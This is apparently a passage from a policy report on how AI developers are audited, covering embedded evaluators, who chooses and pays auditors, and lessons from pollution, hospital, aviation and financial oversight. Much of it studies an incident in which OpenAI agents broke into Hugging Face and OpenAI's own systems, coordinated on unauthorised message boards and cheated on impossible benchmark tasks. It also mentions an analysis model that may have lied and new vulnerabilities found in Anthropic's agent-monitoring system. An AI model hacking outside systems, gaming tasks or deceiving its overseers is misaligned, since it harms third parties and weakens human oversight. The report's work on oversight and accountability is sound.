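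The team then built a model of the regulator's behaviour and estimated it using the experiment. They found that half of the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The threefold figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling inspections had little effect.

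This is consistent with Varas and colleagues, who studied when to inspect one firm, whereas the Gujarat experiment randomised which plants got the extra visits. An AI regulator could use risk to decide which developer or system needs the most attention while keeping the exact inspection date secret. But it might not target inspections as well as the Gujarat regulator did, since a developer's most dangerous model may be one the regulator has never heard of.

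American hospitals provide better evidence on surprise inspections. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, inspects them without notice, typically 18 to 36 months after the previous inspection. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who were admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

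Patients died within 30 days in 7.03% of the 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks and 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admissions in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). It was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. Patients in the two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

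The effect is small, and the interval almost includes zero. When the inspection dates were shuffled 1,000 times, the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the falls from the shuffled dates. Infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly, so nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently.

Mortality went back up after the inspectors left, so staff seem to have behaved differently during the visit, even without advance notice. An auditor who makes a surprise visit to an AI developer may therefore still see unusually careful work. Records from before the visit would give a better picture of an ordinary week.

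### How aviation audits changed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has replaced a fixed audit cycle with continuous monitoring. It audits governments, not airlines, on whether they oversee aviation safety properly. Between 2005 and 2010, ICAO ran a cycle meant to audit each country comprehensively once in six years. A country could change its laws or lose many of its inspectors between audits, and the old findings would still stand.

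ICAO moved to continuous monitoring between 2011 and 2013. Under this method, described in its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2014), each government keeps an online record of its answers to standard audit questions and its progress in fixing earlier problems. ICAO staff use this record and information from other organisations to judge risk. They then decide which countries to visit, and whether each needs a full audit or a shorter mission to check that it has fixed particular problems.

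"Continuous" here means that the record stays open, not that inspectors are always present. This makes the system affordable for an organisation with nearly 200 member countries, but it relies heavily on what governments report about themselves. A country whose record looks safe could go a long time without a full visit. Ofsted took the same risk with schools it had rated outstanding. Aviation safety has changed for many reasons since 2013, so it is hard to tell from accident rates whether the new method works better.

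An AI regulator could ask developers to keep their inventory of models up to date in the same way, and to record any exceptions to their safety rules. These records would help auditors notice what changed between visits. Since developers would write the records themselves, auditors would need to check samples against the developers' systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, so it can watch changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators this kind of access. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous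 risk-taking early. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would be able to follow training, speak to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

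On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

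Anthropic gives most of its other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR was already working inside Anthropic before the September pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week after that work ended, compared with a 113-day delay for the review of the July models. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know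 roughly what is missing, but they still have to take much of the report on trust.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review entirely, but it made no redactions. Evaluators with deeper access may learn more but be able to show the public less of their evidence, because more of it is secret.

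OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are much narrower than Altman's pledge suggested.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Length | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI decides which staff it may speak to |
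| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | Not stated | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests of a model's behaviour after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Can't publish results about models that are only for internal use |
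| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is one of the main reasons for having someone inside the company. An evaluator who stays for six weeks is also closer to a long visit than to continuous monitoring, and a developer could wait until the visit was over to make a risky change.

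Other critics object to the limits on whom evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could discourage the employees with the most worrying information. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

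Apollo's terms include some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the employee said.

### Familiarity and timeliness

An evaluator who spends even a short time inside a company can find problems that an outside test might miss. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A permanent evaluator could repeat such tests whenever the system changed, without negotiating a new visit.

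The longer evaluators stay, however, the more they may come to share their hosts' assumptions. They eat lunch with the people they are assessing, depend on them for explanations and may not want to embarrass them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Some of those factories may have improved between visits, so this doesn't prove that familiarity made auditors lenient, but it is a reason to be careful about leaving the same person in place for years.

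Leicht argues that familiarity is also useful, because employees are more likely to speak openly to evaluators who understand how an AI company works. He thinks evaluators will become tougher once governments require their presence, because they will no longer need the developer's goodwill to stay. He would also rotate them, though he doubts this would remove every blind spot. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is a small sign that close access hasn't yet made METR's evaluators compliant, but that relationship is still new.

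After a rotation, a new evaluator may need months to understand the company's systems. Replacing part of the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. Having someone outside the company check the team's reasoning would also help. Anthropic's current arrangement makes this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes colleagues who could notice if the team was becoming too trusting.

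The risk of embedding auditors is easiest to justify for things that change quickly. If a developer replaces its leading model every two months, occasional visits will miss much, and constant auditing by new teams would be expensive. For slow-moving matters such as board oversight, an annual audit by people who don't work in the building is nearly as timely. The same auditors could also check whether the embedded team had missed any problems or kept quiet about them.

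## What goes wrong when developers choose their evaluators

A developer that chooses its own evaluator also decides whether that evaluator gets a promotion, another contract or another invitation. Both sides know this before the work begins, so an evaluator can become lenient without spending months inside the company.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI relied on three groups, each of which depended on the company in a different way. Its own staff investigated. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It gave METR access but no fee, and METR sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

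### Salaries, contracts and access

| | The developer's own staff | A hired outside firm | An outsider with unpaid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can take away | A job or a promotion | The next contract | Data, computing power and the next invitation |
| Selection | Managers can appoint people they expect to cooperate | The developer can shop around for a cheap or lenient firm | The developer can invite a friendly group, or nobody |
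| Scope | Managers assign the work | The contract lists it | The evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show |
| Publication | Reports normally stay inside the company | The contract usually decides | The developer can often review or redact the text |

These pressures can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose two audit firms never lie, but one reads ambiguous evidence more generously than the other. If each developer rehires whichever firm gave it the better report, the generous firm will get most of the work.

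In the industry's own account, internal teams assess what a model can do and whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and outsiders complement them "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The developer normally decides when it is appropriate. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised this approach because companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Bringing in an outsider only partly fixes this, because a developer that picks the outsider's questions is still writing some of the test.

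Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. METR's short review of Claude Opus 5.5 and its company-approved report on GPT-5.6 Sol are examples. When a developer doesn't name its evaluators, outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator who also sells the developer consulting services or who worked there until a month before the evaluation.

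### METR's terms at OpenAI

The public rarely learns what terms an evaluator had to accept. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an exception, because OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the terms of its Hugging Face investigation. The report shows how much a developer can control without paying a fee.

OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the first day was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that the agents used to communicate. METR had no remit to check this claim. It also could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that the agents had used in training since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

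OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked another firm, asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was reasonable to ask, because its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer could shift some of the blame for the attack onto the benchmark.

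The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. So METR had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the security alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the agreed period.

For the first two of METR's three visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Until that visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was usually the name of an agent that had been organising hundreds of the others. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, but it could have stopped after the first visit and left METR with this misunderstanding.

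The team also checked whether the final set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a developer supplies the evidence.

METR took no payment, as is its policy, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It needed them because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. OpenAI also controlled how quickly METR could run Sol, and raised the limit tenfold between the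 first and third visits. METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the report. One of these concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

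The hope of future access can influence an evaluator who takes no money. The best evidence is an unusually candid footnote in METR's report. The investigators knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this concern "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing suggests that those claims are wrong.

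METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested as a model the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a plane crash.

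### When plants couldn't choose their auditors

The most useful experiment on this problem took place in Gujarat, with the same pollution regulator whose extra inspections had so little effect. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

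Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of these under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
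- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

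Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. The auditors working under the old rules had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and that 73% of plants were just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting better firms.

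About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely high readings under the old rules account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

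Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

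Duflo and colleagues couldn't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they had too few plants to test each one separately and gave every plant under the new rules the same package. The changes may also depend on one another. If they had paid auditors from a central pool but let plants choose them, plants could still have looked for a lenient one. If they had assigned auditors without checking their work, an auditor could have taken the fee and invented the readings, or accepted a bribe.

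The evidence about the accuracy bonuses is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise them. Pollution readings in the audit reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, compared with the trend at plants under the old rules. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, but something else may have changed at the same time.

The experiment is strong evidence for combining checks on auditors' work with rules that stop companies from choosing or paying their own auditors, but it doesn't show that any one of these changes would be enough. It lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

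Pollution is easier to check than the safety of an AI developer, because a second technician can take the same reading at the same pipe. An AI regulator could still check parts of an audit this way, by having a second evaluator run a random fifth of the tests on the same stored model or read a sample of the same logs. If the two evaluators disagreed about whether an agent had hidden its actions, the regulator could read the transcript and decide which evaluator was right.

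Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a lottery for a deep AI audit might have only two or three qualified entrants. Each auditor would also need time to understand the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

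### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The same conflict arose inside Boeing during the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing paid the salaries and controlled the careers of the employees who were authorised to represent the Federal Aviation Administration.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the two crashes, published in September 2020, concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. It described several cases in which the authorised employees failed to represent the regulator. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld an important test result. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly. He judged that the result would be catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four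 seconds.

Boeing had the relevant knowledge in this case. An outside inspector might never have heard about one simulator session, but one who did would have had less reason to keep quiet. An AI developer's safety researcher who gets a worrying result two days before a launch could face a similar choice. Calling that researcher an independent evaluator wouldn't help much if the manager in charge of the launch also decided the researcher's bonus.

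### What internal evaluators do better

Insiders still have large advantages. They know which tests colleagues abandoned, which logs are unreliable and whom to ask about a strange result. They can often examine material too sensitive to show an outsider, and they can start immediately. METR and OpenAI did not agree on an investigation until 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period METR would study. OpenAI's own staff could have started in June, when the security tool raised its alert.

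A developer can also have some of its insiders report directly to the board. Schuett (2023) argues for such a team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He reserves the term "internal audit" for the work of a team that examines whether the company's systems for managing risk work and that answers to the board instead of senior management, rather than applying it to any check by employees.

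His argument draws on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists, such as security or compliance teams, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors stay out of day-to-day work and tell the board whether the others are doing their jobs. In this scheme, safety researchers who test a model and then advise on its release wouldn't count as internal auditors, because they would be reviewing decisions they had helped to make.

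At OpenAI, such a team might have told the board, before the Hugging Face attack, that warnings weren't reaching the company's leaders. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An employee who is afraid to contact a journalist or a regulator might talk to an internal auditor.

Research on other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but most of it can't rule out that well-run companies are simply more likely to invest in internal audit. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last limit is especially serious in AI, where experts still disagree about what good practice is.

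An internal audit team can establish whether staff followed the company's procedures and whether the board has accurate information. It can't give the public independent assurance, because its findings normally stay inside the company. It also can't do much about a reckless board. If directors read a damning report and approved a launch anyway, the internal auditors would have done their job, and nobody outside the company would know. An external auditor could reduce this problem by asking for every internal audit finding from the past year and checking how the board responded.

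### Ways to loosen the developer's hold

Most of the proposed remedies leave the choice of evaluator with the developer and try to limit the damage.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Does it limit control over access and publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | The developer | The developer | No |
| Limits on fee dependence | The developer | The developer, up to a limit | No |
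| Rotation | The developer, which must change its choice periodically | The developer | No |
| Standard terms | The developer | The developer, or nobody | Yes, if the developer accepts them |
| Pooled levy | Whoever runs the fund, if its rules say so | All the developers together | Only if the fund sets terms |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Partly, because the insurer can refuse cover |

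**Cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of it, and one who left last year may be reviewing a friend's work. The main objection is that developers have trained or employed many of the people who understand frontier models, so a strict rule could leave few qualified auditors. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by, for example, letting a former OpenAI engineer audit Google immediately but requiring a two-year wait before auditing OpenAI.

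**Limits on fee dependence.** A regulator could forbid an audit firm from earning more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, so that the firm could afford to lose any client. Such a limit would be hard to meet because there are so few clients. Six developers and chip companies signed the White House Accord. If a specialist firm audited all six for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its revenue, so the firm could not comply with a 15% limit. A regulator could exempt new firms for a few years, or set a higher limit until the market grows.

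Large consulting firms would meet the limit easily, but that wouldn't make them independent. A $500 million contract with a developer is only 1% of revenue for a $50 billion firm, but the partner responsible for the contract would still badly want to keep it. A rule against selling other services to an audit client would address this more directly. Neither rule would affect an evaluator like METR, which charges nothing and depends on access.

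**Rotation.** Requiring a new auditor every few years prevents one firm from treating a developer as a permanent source of income. But Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, at least on paper, and its auditors still filed false reports. A firm that loses a client to rotation can use its reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation would work better if someone other than the developer chose the replacement. American lawmakers considered mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, with support from three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it didn't become law.

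Evaluators could set standard minimum terms and refuse to work for any developer that rejects them. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets such terms for independence, access and transparency. Brundage and colleagues also favour standard terms, because they stop developers from choosing whichever evaluator asks for least. If every evaluator insisted on naming itself, publishing who chose the scope and marking each redaction, a developer could no longer get a less transparent review by going elsewhere.

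A developer can get around a voluntary standard by hiring an evaluator that hasn't adopted it. An evaluator that holds out for better terms may lose its access and the work to a less demanding competitor. However, few organisations can test a frontier model for the most serious dangers, so if most of them insisted on the standard, a developer would have trouble finding a credible replacement. Readers could also discount a review whose author hadn't met the standard, and lawmakers could go further by not counting it as an audit.

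Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Evaluators have relied partly on philanthropy, which is unpredictable and too small to support a large industry. With a fund, an evaluator that upset one developer wouldn't necessarily lose its income. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

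The Forum belongs to the developers, so an evaluator that embarrassed one company might still fear the whole industry. A company could also refuse to pay into a voluntary fund, or threaten to leave it after a bad report. A compulsory levy with an independent board would address both problems. The board would also need to assign the evaluators. The Gujarat researchers expected a central pool to do little good if plants could still choose their own auditors.

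**Mandatory insurance.** Several proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety standards. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay the IVO. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. A lenient auditor gets paid even if an accident follows, but an insurer has to pay the resulting claims, so it has its own reason to hire a tough evaluator. It can also charge careless developers more.

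However, insurers care only about losses they would have to pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion. The expected damage is $110 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion per accident, the insurer's expected cost is $11 million a year, so it has a financial interest in preventing only a tenth of the expected damage. The other $99 million comes from the $100 billion catastrophe, which is the kind regulators worry about most.

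A higher limit would give the insurer a larger stake, though no private insurer could cover every possible disaster. But many precautions work against accidents of all sizes. An insurer that made a developer isolate its test agents properly to avoid a $10 million claim would also reduce the chance of a much worse accident. This argument is much weaker for dangers that have no smaller version, such as help with a biological weapon.

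It is also unclear whether insurers want the business. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover those risks. If insurance were compulsory and every insurer refused to cover a developer, unelected companies would in effect have banned it. If an insurer agreed, it might use its evaluator's report only to set the premium and keep the report private. A law could require the insurer to send the report to a regulator and to state which risks the policy excludes.

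## How a central body could approve auditors and schedules

Mandatory insurance would move the choice of auditor from the developer to an insurer. A government could instead choose the auditor, or let the developer choose and keep the right to reject that choice. Canadian departments mostly approve their own evaluation plans, and no American law yet requires an AI developer to seek approval for its auditor. But regulators of privacy, banking and accounting have tried several ways of selecting or approving auditors.

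### What a central body can approve

A central body could approve an audit's schedule, auditor, scope or final report. If it approves only one of these, the developer still has plenty of freedom to shape the audit. A body that approves only the schedule can require an audit every March, but the developer can hire a lenient firm to spend a week on one chatbot. If the body approves only the auditor, the developer can hire a demanding firm and give it a narrow scope.

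Scope is the hardest part of an audit plan to approve, because an official cannot notice that a model is missing from the plan without knowing that the model exists. The official would therefore need a full inventory of the developer's models, with penalties for the developer if it omits any.

Officials who review the final report can improve an audit by sending back an incomplete report, for example if the auditor never looked at internal models. But if they could also change the conclusions, they could protect a favoured company or damage one that had annoyed the government. A law could let officials demand missing work but forbid them to alter a finding.

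The approval process also needs a rule for when the official doesn't answer. An overworked office will approve everything if silence counts as approval, but treating silence as refusal would keep the audit from starting, which might suit the developer. The approving body could avoid both problems by naming a reserve auditor, who takes the job if nobody has made a decision by a set date.

### One audit under four kinds of approval

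Suppose Developer X must be audited each March. It wants to hire Firm Y, which tends to interpret ambiguous evidence in developers' favor, and to exclude an internal research model from the audit. Whether it can do either depends on the regulator's powers.

| Kind of approval | What happens to X's plan | How X can still steer the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | X tells the regulator its plan. The regulator can complain, but Y does the audit | X chooses the firm, the length and the scope |
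| Veto over a nominee | The regulator rejects Y because Y sold X consulting work last year. X nominates Firm Z | X decides whom to nominate next, and can nominate late so that another refusal would delay the audit |
| Licensing of a pool | The regulator has already licensed seven firms, and X hires one of them | X can hire the most lenient of the seven, and replace it if the report is harsh |
| Direct appointment | The regulator sends Firm W and writes a scope that includes the research model | X controls the records, staff and computers that W needs, and can offer W's employees jobs later |

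Vetoing a developer's choice of auditor and licensing auditors in advance can both lead to the same auditor. Suppose ten firms want the work and three are unfit to do it. With a veto, the developer nominates the most lenient firm and works down its list until the regulator accepts one. With licensing, the regulator excludes the three unfit firms beforehand, and the developer hires the most lenient of the other seven. Either way, the developer gets the most lenient fit firm. If the regulator picked one of the seven at random, the developer would have only a one-in-seven chance of getting that firm.

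The main advantage of a veto is that the regulator can consider whether a particular firm should audit a particular developer. A firm might be fit to audit Google but not X, if X is its biggest client. Licensing lets the regulator watch a firm's work over many audits and exclude it if the work is poor. A regulator could have both powers.

Even direct appointment doesn't guarantee an auditor access to a developer's records. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR at first saw only the transcripts that OpenAI had found for it. A government appointee with no legal right to the records would depend on the developer in much the same way.

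### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has for years used a veto over some companies' choice of assessor. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, but a senior FTC official had to approve the choice.

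Facebook used the accounting firm PwC, whose report covering February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this might have affected up to 87 million people.

PwC was well qualified, so a stricter check of its credentials would probably have made no difference. The FTC's next order, in 2019, suggests that it saw the problem in how the assessors worked. The order required them to gather facts and do sampling and testing themselves, rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC can now remove the assessor as well as approve the selection.

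In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor working under these terms had found gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. This is some evidence that better terms lead to tougher findings. But the assessor was also examining a redesigned privacy programme, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

An official who approves an AI auditor without seeing its test plan could repeat the mistake of 2012. The official should at least find out which evidence the auditor will collect itself and which it will accept from the developer.

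### Skilled-person reviews in the UK

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a financial firm to provide a report by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm may hire only an expert whom the FCA has nominated or approved. Since 2013, the FCA has also been able to appoint the expert itself. The firm pays in both cases.

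The FCA's power to appoint a reviewer itself probably makes its veto more effective. A firm that kept nominating unsuitable reviewers could lose its say, so it has a reason to nominate a good one at the start. The FCA also sets the scope of the review. When the firm hires the reviewer, the contract must allow the reviewer to share concerns with the FCA, so the firm can't use confidentiality to prevent this.

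These reviews can be slow. In January 2014 the FCA announced a skilled-person review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. The reviewers delivered their final report in September 2016, and a parliamentary committee first published the full text in February 2018. The review covered several years of lending, and a narrower one would take less time. But an AI developer could replace its leading model several times in two and a half years.

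The FCA uses skilled persons when it has a particular concern, not as a substitute for routine supervision. An AI regulator could similarly let developers choose their annual auditors from a licensed pool, but appoint the reviewer itself after a serious incident.

### How the United States oversees financial auditors

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States, but the board doesn't approve individual appointments. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, as a nonprofit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

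The companies still choose their auditors, but the formal decision is made by a committee of independent directors rather than the executives who prepared the accounts. The White House Accord's board committees could play a similar role at AI developers if their members were independent enough to hire an auditor the chief executive didn't like.

PCAOB inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and the rest at least once every three years. At each firm, they choose some audits and read the working papers. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts in those audits weren't necessarily wrong. The inspectors also deliberately look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

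The high rates show that registration doesn't guarantee good work. They are also the best argument for inspecting auditors, because investors who saw only the final opinions couldn't have known how thin the evidence was. An AI regulator would need similar files, but the Illinois Act's limits on notes and copies could prevent auditors from keeping them.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed regulating AI through what she calls "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for clients by finding better or cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

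Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance can't keep up. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version of the idea, and a nonprofit called Fathom turned it into model legislation. The licensed bodies in these proposals are called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

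Competition improves safety only if the government can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. This is difficult when the harm is very rare. Suppose that each client of a strict IVO has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each client of a lenient one has a 2% chance. If each IVO oversees five developers for ten years, the lenient one has about a 36% chance of seeing no catastrophes, and the strict one has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. A government that waited for catastrophes before judging IVOs could easily withdraw the wrong licence.

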